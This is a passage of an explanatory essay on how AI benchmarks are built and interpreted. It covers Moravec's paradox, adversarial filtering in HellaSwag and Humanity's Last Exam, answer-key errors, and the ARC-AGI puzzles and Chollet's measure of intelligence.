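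In December 2024 Erdil forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Two years later, the contrast between AI's abilities in mathematics and housework supports his forecast. It is only modest support for the evolutionary theory, because models were already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote, and someone who had simply followed that trend would have made the same forecast.

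The popular rule also hides changes in what "AI" refers to. Multiplication was easy for the computers of the 1950s. But Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observed in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that language models could solve extremely hard college-level problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. A task can therefore move to another cell of the table when engineers build a different kind of machine.

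### Comparing difficulty for people and for AI

A fair test would start from a list of tasks that somebody drew up for another purpose. Researchers would rate each task's difficulty for people without looking at AI results, measure how often AI succeeds, and rank the tasks both ways. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the rankings. With n tasks and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

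where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1, so the popular rule predicts a clearly negative number.

The obvious list of tasks to use is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of more than 19,000 work tasks, though even this leaves out things that nobody is paid to do and things that nobody can do. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored the whole catalogue using Erdil's ideas. Management, science and engineering scored as the easiest kinds of work to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. But three AI models assigned the scores from task descriptions, and Schaal did not check them against what AI could actually do, so the index shows what the theory implies but does not test it.

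Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured performance by giving 41 language models work based on 6,648 O*NET tasks and asking people with experience of each job to rate the results. The models' work was acceptable without editing 60% of the time. The success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people. If time is a fair stand-in for difficulty, the models did only slightly worse on tasks that are harder for people.

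Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, despite being close to the bottom of Schaal's ranking. Legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The difference comes largely from the tasks included. Mertens and colleagues had first used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save little time, and they excluded purely physical work. The study therefore covered repairers' written tasks but not the repairs themselves, so it provides little evidence about the part of the paradox that concerns movement.

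Records of everyday use have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its model Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks requiring a college degree and 70% of those requiring less than a high school education. Claude judged both whether it had succeeded and how much schooling each task required. Anthropic also acknowledges that users tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to complete successfully.

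Smaller studies have calculated correlations directly and found them to be positive. *HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52 between human and language-model scores across 19 combinations of text task and language. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared the relative difficulty of puzzles for people and models within five families, including mazes and sudoku. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, ranging from 0.60 to 0.72.

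Models can do better overall on items that people find easier and still depart from that pattern on particular items. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people got right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human answers were wrong. *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models understand other people's minds, found the opposite exception. Human agreement and model accuracy were similar on most of its tasks, but on some "percept" tasks the human experts agreed every time and the models averaged below 30%. The paper calls this Moravec's paradox, though answering a question in a test of social understanding is quite different from seeing as a one-year-old does.

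These results count against the popular rule, at least for written tasks and puzzles, but they are compatible with Moravec's narrower claim. A sudoku that needs more steps may be harder for both people and AI, even though sudoku as a whole is easier for AI and folding shirts is easier for people. A single scale of difficulty would not separate these two comparisons. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by rating each question on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds. They can then predict that a model will fail a question that demands more of one ability than the model has, even if the model is strong in the others. They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 existing tasks and predicted success on individual questions better than methods that did not use such ratings. However, all the questions were for language models, and a test of Moravec's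 claim would have to compare physical tasks such as folding laundry with reasoning tasks such as proving theorems.

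## Test questions kept because AI models fail them

Moravec's paradox is appealing partly because of which tasks people happen to notice, but test makers sometimes select tasks on purpose. In adversarial filtering, they collect many questions, run an AI model on all of them and keep the ones it gets wrong. The model used to choose the questions, here called the filter model, will do badly on the finished test however capable it is.

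### HellaSwag

The method comes from *SWAG* (2018), a test of common sense about everyday events. Each question gave a caption from a video and four possible continuations. One was the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. People scored 88% and models at the time scored less than 60%, but a newer language model called BERT soon reached 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, doubted that BERT had acquired common sense. When they trained and tested it on SWAG's endings without the captions, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, while guessing would have given 25%. BERT had apparently learned to tell machine-written text from human text. SWAG's filtering was meant to prevent this by removing endings with a recognisable style, but the filter models were too weak to catch the patterns that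 BERT found.

Zellers and colleagues then built a new test, with the larger version of BERT as the filter:

1. They took the opening of a video description or a how-to article, together with its real continuation. In one of them, a woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away.
2. They had OpenAI's first GPT model write a large stock of wrong endings for each opening.
3. They split the questions at random and trained BERT on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones. A model with this job is called a discriminator.
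4. In the other 20%, they replaced the generated endings that BERT recognised easily with new ones from the stock. They then split the questions again and repeated the process until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
5. They paid people to judge the surviving endings, and replaced any wrong ending that someone found realistic.

The last step selects questions that people answer correctly. People at first scored 60% on the video questions. They scored 94% after several rounds of replacement, once the researchers had kept only the 25,000 openings on which people agreed most. This filtering was reasonable, because a question with two sensible endings is flawed, but it also removed questions that people found hard. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles also screen for human success.

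On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, a gap of 48.3 points. The human score is for the majority vote of five people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. Zellers and colleagues estimated that, unless algorithms improved, a model would need more than 100,000 years of training on one graphics chip to reach the human score. Four years later, in 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

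### A 100-point gap between equals

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and whether one misses a question doesn't depend on whether the other does. They both get the same 640 right (80% of 80%) and both miss the same 40. The person alone gets 160 right and the AI alone gets another 160 right, so the average gap between them is zero.

Suppose a test maker now keeps only the 160 questions that the person got right and the AI got wrong. The person scored 100% on these and the AI scored 0%, so the measured gap is 100 points, even though neither the person nor the AI has changed. If the test maker had instead kept all 200 questions that the AI got wrong, the gap would have been 80 points, because the person got 80% of them right.

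The result of a retest depends on why the person and the AI made their errors. If the errors were random, each has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on any attempt, so both would get about 128 of the 160 right and the gap would vanish. If both would repeat the same errors, the person would again get all 160 right and the AI none.

| Questions kept | Gap on first test | Retest if errors were chance | Retest if errors are stable |
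|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 160 only the person got right | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| The 160 only the AI got right | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Results can also be partly stable. If each result repeats with probability s, and is otherwise a fresh attempt with an 80% chance of success, the person's expected score on the kept questions is s + 0.8(1 − s) and the AI's is 0.8(1 − s), a difference of s. A retest gap of 60 points would therefore mean that 60% of the results were stable.

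A gap that persists on a retest is real, but only for those 160 questions. Someone who wanted to show that AI was far ahead could publish the opposite set, on which the AI leads by 100 points, and that gap would persist too. To find out who is better at this kind of question in general, we would need new, unfiltered questions from the same source, and on those humans and the AI would tie.

The errors that real models make seem to be partly random and partly stable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They chose prompts that are easy for people and that they would be surprised to see a leading model fail. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, and given several tries they had some success in every group of related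 prompts. They averaged only 85.8% when scored on consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. A test maker who kept every prompt that one of these models had failed once would probably see part of the gap between humans and AI disappear on a retest. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the models also had a weakness in that area.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered test of recent years is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised the test and collected questions from experts around the world. Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers ran it on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the question called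 for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still be submitted if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screening. Human experts then reviewed these, and the first public version had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. Fewer than one in five attempts therefore produced a question that the models failed, even though the contributors were specialists trying to write such questions. The finished exam, on which the models fail nearly every question, doesn't show how rarely those attempts succeeded.

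The leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low by design. They explain that models scored above zero on questions they had failed during screening because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The published scores are thus something like the retest in the example. A few of the original failures were due to chance, but most happened again.

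Scores have risen a great deal since. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which reports independent test runs, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%.

Comparing this with people is harder. *ReThinker* (2026) gives human experts an average of more than 90%, but Phan and colleagues report no human score, and the study of human-AI complementarity discussed earlier found that people scored below 20%. People lead Opus 5.5 by at least 28 points on the higher figure and trail it by more than 41 on the lower one. Both figures could be roughly right for different human baselines. A specialist may answer most questions in one narrow field, but nobody specialises in all of the more than 100 subjects the exam covers. By *ReThinker*'s count, mathematics makes up 45% of the questions without images, which favours mathematicians.

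### Errors in the answer key

When a model keeps failing a question, the answer key may be wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. In later checks by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, but if 15% of the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

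Filtering increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the filter model can answer 80% of the other 970. It fails 194 of those. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 30, because its correct answers don't match the key. The filtered set then has about 224 questions, and 13% of them have a wrong key, up from 3%. If the filter model could answer 95% of the sound questions, it would fail only about 49, and the share with a wrong key would be 38%. Better filter models therefore leave a higher proportion of bad questions, unless the human reviewers catch them.

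Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that faulty questions can lower models' scores and distort comparisons between them. They produced a checked version of the exam, HLE-Verified, and FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set.

### How filtering changes the ranking of models

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each answer 80% of the 1,000 questions correctly, again with independent errors. If a test maker keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% on them and B scores 80%. B would still score far higher than A on those questions if it answered only 60% of the full set correctly.

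Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this effect in real tests. They took four existing sets of language questions and filtered each set separately with each of 18 models. Their method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representation of the questions, removes rather than rewrites the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. They then tested all the models on every filtered set.

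Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. A model usually fell several places when researchers used it to filter the test, and it never rose.

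Some of the reordering was probably noise. Phang and colleagues note that when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change the order. On two of the four tests, stronger models still tended to come out ahead. BERT also kept first place on HellaSwag, although Zellers and colleagues had used it as the filter, perhaps because it had started with a large enough lead. But noise does not explain why the filter model never rose in the ranking, since noise would sometimes have moved it up.

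The filters also tended to keep questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several filter models might spread the penalty more fairly, as Humanity's Last Exam did to some extent by screening with models from three companies. Combining filters would not remove the disputed questions, because every filter they tried tended to keep them.

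Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A developer can climb the rankings with a model that makes just as many errors as the model used to filter the questions, as long as the errors are different. Filtering can also remove whole skills from the test. If the filter model handles negation well, the test may contain hardly any questions about negation, and a new model that handles it badly will lose very few points. They would rather have test makers cover the full range of a task, check the answers thoroughly and use enough questions to detect small differences between models.

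### Bowman's warning about understating AI

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, calls absolute scores on tests made of questions kept because models fail them "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. On many language tests, the official answer is whatever most of the labellers chose, and reasonable people sometimes read a sentence differently from the majority. A careful reader would therefore also score zero on a test made up only of the questions on which they disagreed with the majority.

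He objected mainly to how other researchers used the results. He found papers that cited scores on a filtered test as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that people had written the questions to fool a model. Researchers also kept citing the failures of outdated models. One well-known 2017 paper showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage could mislead reading-comprehension systems. The best of those systems scored 39 out of 100 on the paper's harder set of altered passages. A 2019 model scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current AI.

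Bowman thinks that understating what AI can do is harmful because people who can see that a system works will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't, including when those researchers warn about its dangers, and because society will prepare less well for more capable systems. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether much better models already exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. By this standard, it was misleading in 2025 to report that leading models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam without also mentioning the screening.

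He explicitly sets aside whether a filtered test can show which of two models is better. A large difference between their scores is still some evidence that one is better, provided that neither model served as the filter and neither resembles the filter model much more closely than the other does.

### What filtered tests are good for

Supporters of filtering can point out that ordinary tests were becoming too easy for models. Bowman and Dahl, who oppose filtering as a general solution, report that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, had to reject most of the tasks researchers offered them in 2019 because BERT already did as well as a majority vote of people. Removing easy questions can also let a test distinguish good models with far fewer questions. A few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting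 one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The top scores on Humanity's Last Exam were still below the maximum almost two years after its release, though errors in the answer key may account for part of the gap.

Filtering can also direct research towards things that models do badly. High scores on SWAG had suggested that machines were close to human common sense, and HellaSwag encouraged researchers to doubt this. The best evidence for that doubt came from hiding the captions in SWAG, which showed directly that BERT could do well without seeing what the endings were supposed to follow. A low score on HellaSwag was weaker evidence, because the researchers had kept replacing endings until BERT got them wrong.

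Zellers and colleagues wanted tests to change along with the models. Whenever a model mastered one version, researchers would use it to filter the next, and they could call the underlying task solved only when nobody could build another test. This applies the criterion of no remaining gap to a single task, and if a capable model still makes occasional mistakes, researchers can always collect enough of them for another test. Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition that measures how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each of several systems. If experts need five attempts to defeat one model and 500 to defeat another, we learn much more about the two models than we would from knowing only that both can be defeated.

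A filtered test can show that a model has a particular weakness if the model fails the questions again on fresh attempts, people answer them reliably and someone has checked the answer key. It can also show progress. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from below 10% to 61.4%. Chance can explain only a small part of that rise, since the models used to screen the questions scored little better when the organisers retested them. Some of the rise may still have come from newer models making different errors from the screening models, as well as fewer.

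A filtered test leaves out the questions that the AI answered correctly, so the size of the gap between human and AI scores does not show how far AI is behind people in general. Test makers could partly correct for this by publishing how many questions they discarded, or by giving people and models a random sample of the discarded questions.

Phan and colleagues say that even a high score on their exam would show only expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, not general intelligence or the ability to do research independently. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

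## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI

The ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) puzzles are another test whose makers chose tasks partly because AI does badly at them. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, they require no specialist knowledge, and they come with a theory of intelligence that explains why failing them should matter. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

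### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that developers can "buy" skill for a machine with hand-written knowledge or training data. In the extreme case, a program could store a huge number of video game situations, each with a good move, and play by copying the move from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it could hardly cope with anything unlike them.

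Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It could only play a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. After practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, it beat top human players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs, since nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it. Chollet argues that people who complain about the AI effect confuse a program with the process that produced it. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the researchers who wrote it.

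### The formula

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified notation, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × Σ p(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

Here C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to a chosen skill level, so a system that often fails to reach that level scores lower. The value term combines that skill level with a weight for how much we care about the task.

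The other three terms measure information by the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that performs the task well enough, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X.

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training: [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
- Experience is the relevant new information that training offers. At each step it is H(S | system so far) − H(S | system so far, new data), and Chollet adds up the steps and divides by H(S). A slow learner that needs to see the same thing many times accumulates more experience than a fast one.
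- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when we have both the initial system and B, the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly: H(S | B, initial system) / H(S). It is zero if the simplest answer to the training examples also works on the test.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 200 bits of it, so their priors are 0.2. The generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first needs training worth 300 bits, and the second learns more slowly and needs 800. Leaving out the value term, the first scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If a developer builds 900 bits of the solution into a third system, its priors are 0.9 and its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.1, so it scores at most about 0.11, even if it performs the task perfectly.

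Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something, so Chollet proposed using approximations. The result still depends on the choice of tasks. Chollet accepted this and chose tasks that matter to people, while insisting that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

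*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet himself offered his definition as a useful target for research and said that other definitions might be valid too.

### Core knowledge and a sample puzzle

Because prior knowledge is hard to measure, Chollet recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He based ARC on core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what people know at birth or learn very early. It covers four areas: objects and how they behave, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles therefore contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains, a test in English would disadvantage any person or AI that had not learned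 English.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. Suppose the red object moves three cells right in the first example and five cells down in the second. A solver first has to see the coloured cells as two objects, then notice that the blue one stays put and the red one keeps its shape. "Move three cells right" fits only the first example, while "move towards the blue object until they touch" fits both. The solver must then draw the whole output for a new grid, and the answer is correct only if the output's height and width and the colour of every cell are right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and ARC Prize now allows two.

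Each puzzle has about three examples and uses at most ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Researchers usually give AI models the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, while people see pictures.

Chollet himself listed several weaknesses of ARC. He had not measured the generalization difficulty of any puzzle or shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and he was not sure that the puzzles captured core knowledge correctly. He also wrote that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. This rule is hard to apply to language models, whose training text covers far more than core knowledge.

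### From learning efficiency to a definition by gap

ARC Prize has published two definitions of AGI. The first is a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. This follows closely from Chollet's theory if the scope is human tasks. Under the second, which ARC Prize gave when it launched ARC-AGI-2, AI reaches AGI when no tasks remain that are easy for people but hard for AI. ARC Prize presented this gap as a sign that AI still lacks the ability to acquire new skills efficiently.

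The second definition doesn't follow from the first. Chollet's formula averages over tasks, while the gap definition allows no exceptions. Suppose people score 1 on each of ten equally valued tasks, and an AI learns nine of them twice as efficiently as people but can't learn the tenth. The AI's average is 1.8, so it is more intelligent than people by the formula, but it isn't AGI by the gap definition.

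A system might also close the gap without learning efficiently, because its developers could train it heavily on every task that people find easy. ARC Prize has a good reply, since its definition also covers tasks that nobody has invented yet. Developers can't train a system on a puzzle that someone will write next year, so a system that kept solving such puzzles would have to generalise, though it might still need far more practice than a person.

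Chollet's paper is in some ways more cautious than the definition that ARC Prize later drew from it. He described general intelligence as a spectrum that depends on the range of tasks, "not a binary property". He also held that a fair comparison of intelligence must fix a level of skill and measure how much experience each side needs to reach it. In his view, comparing the highest skill each can reach does not compare their intelligence. By that standard, the percentage of puzzles solved needs to be reported with how much practice the solver had.

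### What the human scores mean

Chollet at first had little evidence that people could solve ARC-AGI-1, only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people later took the private evaluation set, scored 97% and 98%, and solved every puzzle between them. In a larger study on public puzzles, the average participant scored about 64%.

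ARC Prize tested the second set on people much more thoroughly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes sessions in which 400 people worked on 1,417 candidate puzzles. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, spending an average of 2.3 minutes on it. They received $5 for each one they solved, plus a fee for attending. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts.

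The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is therefore true because of how ARC Prize selected the puzzles. It is still useful, because it means that untrained people can find the answer to every puzzle, which we can't say of every question in Humanity's Last Exam. But it doesn't show that any one person could solve them all, or that most people could solve each one. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is a 56% chance that at least two of them succeed, which is enough to keep the puzzle in the test.

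The average tester solved 60% of the puzzles. This is the better figure for comparing one AI system with one ordinary person, though it probably overstates people's ability slightly, because ARC Prize had already removed the puzzles that almost nobody solved. People who fail 40% of the puzzles even with two attempts are finding them fairly hard, not solving them "effortlessly", as ARC Prize says humans do.

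Pooling the answers of several solvers raises AI scores as well. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of AI models on 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model got all ten grids right in 23% of the puzzles. In 69%, every grid was solved by at least one model. Comparisons between people and AI should therefore match panels with panels or individuals with individuals.

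### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The first successful entries used program search. A programmer writes a set of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, and the computer tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into the correct output. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles this way.

The winner of the 2024 contest reached about 54% with a language model that had extra training on ARC puzzles and trained further during the test. That December, an early version of o3 scored 76% at its cheaper setting and 88% at its more expensive one. The cheaper setting cost about $200 per puzzle, compared with $0.25 for the contest winner.

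AI scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize excluded from the evaluation sets every puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved, and studied the mistakes of recent reasoning models to write new puzzles that would be hard for them. Some of the new puzzles involve several rules that affect each other, and others use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. ARC Prize estimated that the early o3 would score 4%, and the version that OpenAI released in spring 2025 scored about 3%. The average human score was only about 4 points lower than on ARC-AGI-1, though the two figures come from different groups of people. The drop of some 70 points for o3 shows that it had real weaknesses, but the drop was that large partly because ARC Prize had deliberately looked for them.

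Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Solver | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Average human tester | 60% | $17 |
| March 2025 | Early o3 (estimate) | 4% | $200 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| November 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | not given |

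The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and the company Poetiq come from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Contest entries score lower than commercial models partly because they have to run offline on a small computing budget. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, used a fairly small language model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, about 31 points above the average tester and 9 below the panel. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes this as the first award of the ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, and plans an ARC-AGI-4 about inventing new ideas.

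ARC Prize publishes costs because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. But Chollet's formula penalizes practice, not running costs, so it would give a low score to a solver that had practised on thousands of similar puzzles, even if that solver cost very little to run.

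### Practice on similar puzzles

Scores may have risen because AI has become better at reasoning in general, or because it has been trained on puzzles like these. There is good evidence that such practice helps a great deal. Mondorf and colleagues trained a model with only 18 million parameters from scratch on their own puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each, it got 77.4% right, more than any of the much larger reasoning models they tested, although those were given only three examples.

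The big commercial models have probably had some practice too. In his post on the o3 result, Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the puzzles ARC Prize publishes for training, which the rules allowed. A year later, ARC Prize found signs that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC data. The prompt gave the grids as digits and did not mention colours, but the model matched the digits to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, describes this as evidence of overfitting, meaning that a model has become too closely adapted to one test.

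The colour codes show that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC material, but not that it had memorised any answers, and the evaluation puzzles were not public. It could still have become familiar with the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle writers like. Human testers had no such preparation, so part of the model's score may reflect practice rather than ability to learn.

Practice can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, more than five years after the first set of puzzles became public, so its training data presumably included them too. Yet it scored only 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2.

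Systems built only for the puzzles pose a different problem. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to a model with 7 million parameters that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, more than four times GPT-4.5's score, although GPT-4.5 could pass the Turing test and the small model could only do puzzles. Another winner, CompressARC, trained only on the puzzle it was solving and still scored between 20% and 34%. By Chollet's formula that is impressive, since the system had almost no prior knowledge or experience, but nobody would call it more intelligent than GPT-4.5. The formula can avoid ranking it above GPT-4.5 only by averaging over many kinds of task, which ARC doesn't do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

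Program search also still works to some extent, even though ARC Prize tried to exclude it. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for far less than a cent each.

It is harder to say what Poetiq's 54% measured. According to The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*, Poetiq's system has a general-purpose model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code, corrects errors and combines several attempts. Poetiq agreed that this solver is specialised for ARC but said the larger system behind it is meant for general use. The same is true of the Chen result, because a contest entry only needs to be good at ARC puzzles.

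### Right answers from unintended rules

A model could also reach the right grid through a rule that happens to fit the examples, without understanding the idea the puzzle's author had in mind. Researchers have studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the original ARC may have been too hard to be useful for research. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 was still far behind people on the ConceptARC puzzles.

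Two years later, AI and human scores were about level. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When o3 was given the grids as digits and could run code, it got 75.6% right on a single attempt, compared with 73% for people. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the intended one.

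In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person described the rule in almost those words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each shape's colour, and remove the first two. The digits were only labels, so this rule fitted every example by accident, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle Claude used a similar unintended rule and got the right answer.

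About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% for people. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the rules people gave for correct answers. If we count only correct answers with an intended rule, o3 scores about 55%. People score 54% if none of their unclassified rules were intended, and 68% if all of them were. People also saw pictures while o3 saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people would give more unintended or wrong rules if they worked from digits.

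The models did much worse when they saw pictures, sometimes failing even when they had found the intended rule. With the ability to run code, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Psychologists distinguish performance on a particular test from competence, the underlying ability. The scores overstated o3's competence with the concepts when it saw digits and understated it when it saw pictures.

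A standard ARC puzzle usually has only one test grid, so a partly right rule can easily pass. Mondorf and colleagues used ten grids, which is a stricter check. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. They did not test people, who would also make careless mistakes. Someone who got each grid right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all ten in only about 60% of puzzles. They also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations inside the model even when their rules were different. This suggests that the model had learned some general concepts, though they did not show that it used them to find its answers.

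Shortcuts therefore explain some of the models' success but probably not most of the rise in scores. Even without the answers based on unintended or wrong rules, o3 got more than half of the ConceptARC puzzles right. Beger and colleagues warn that the original ARC puzzles may be more resistant to shortcuts, although their early experiments suggest that models have also adapted too closely to those puzzles' use of digits for colours.

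### The case that ARC detected reasoning models

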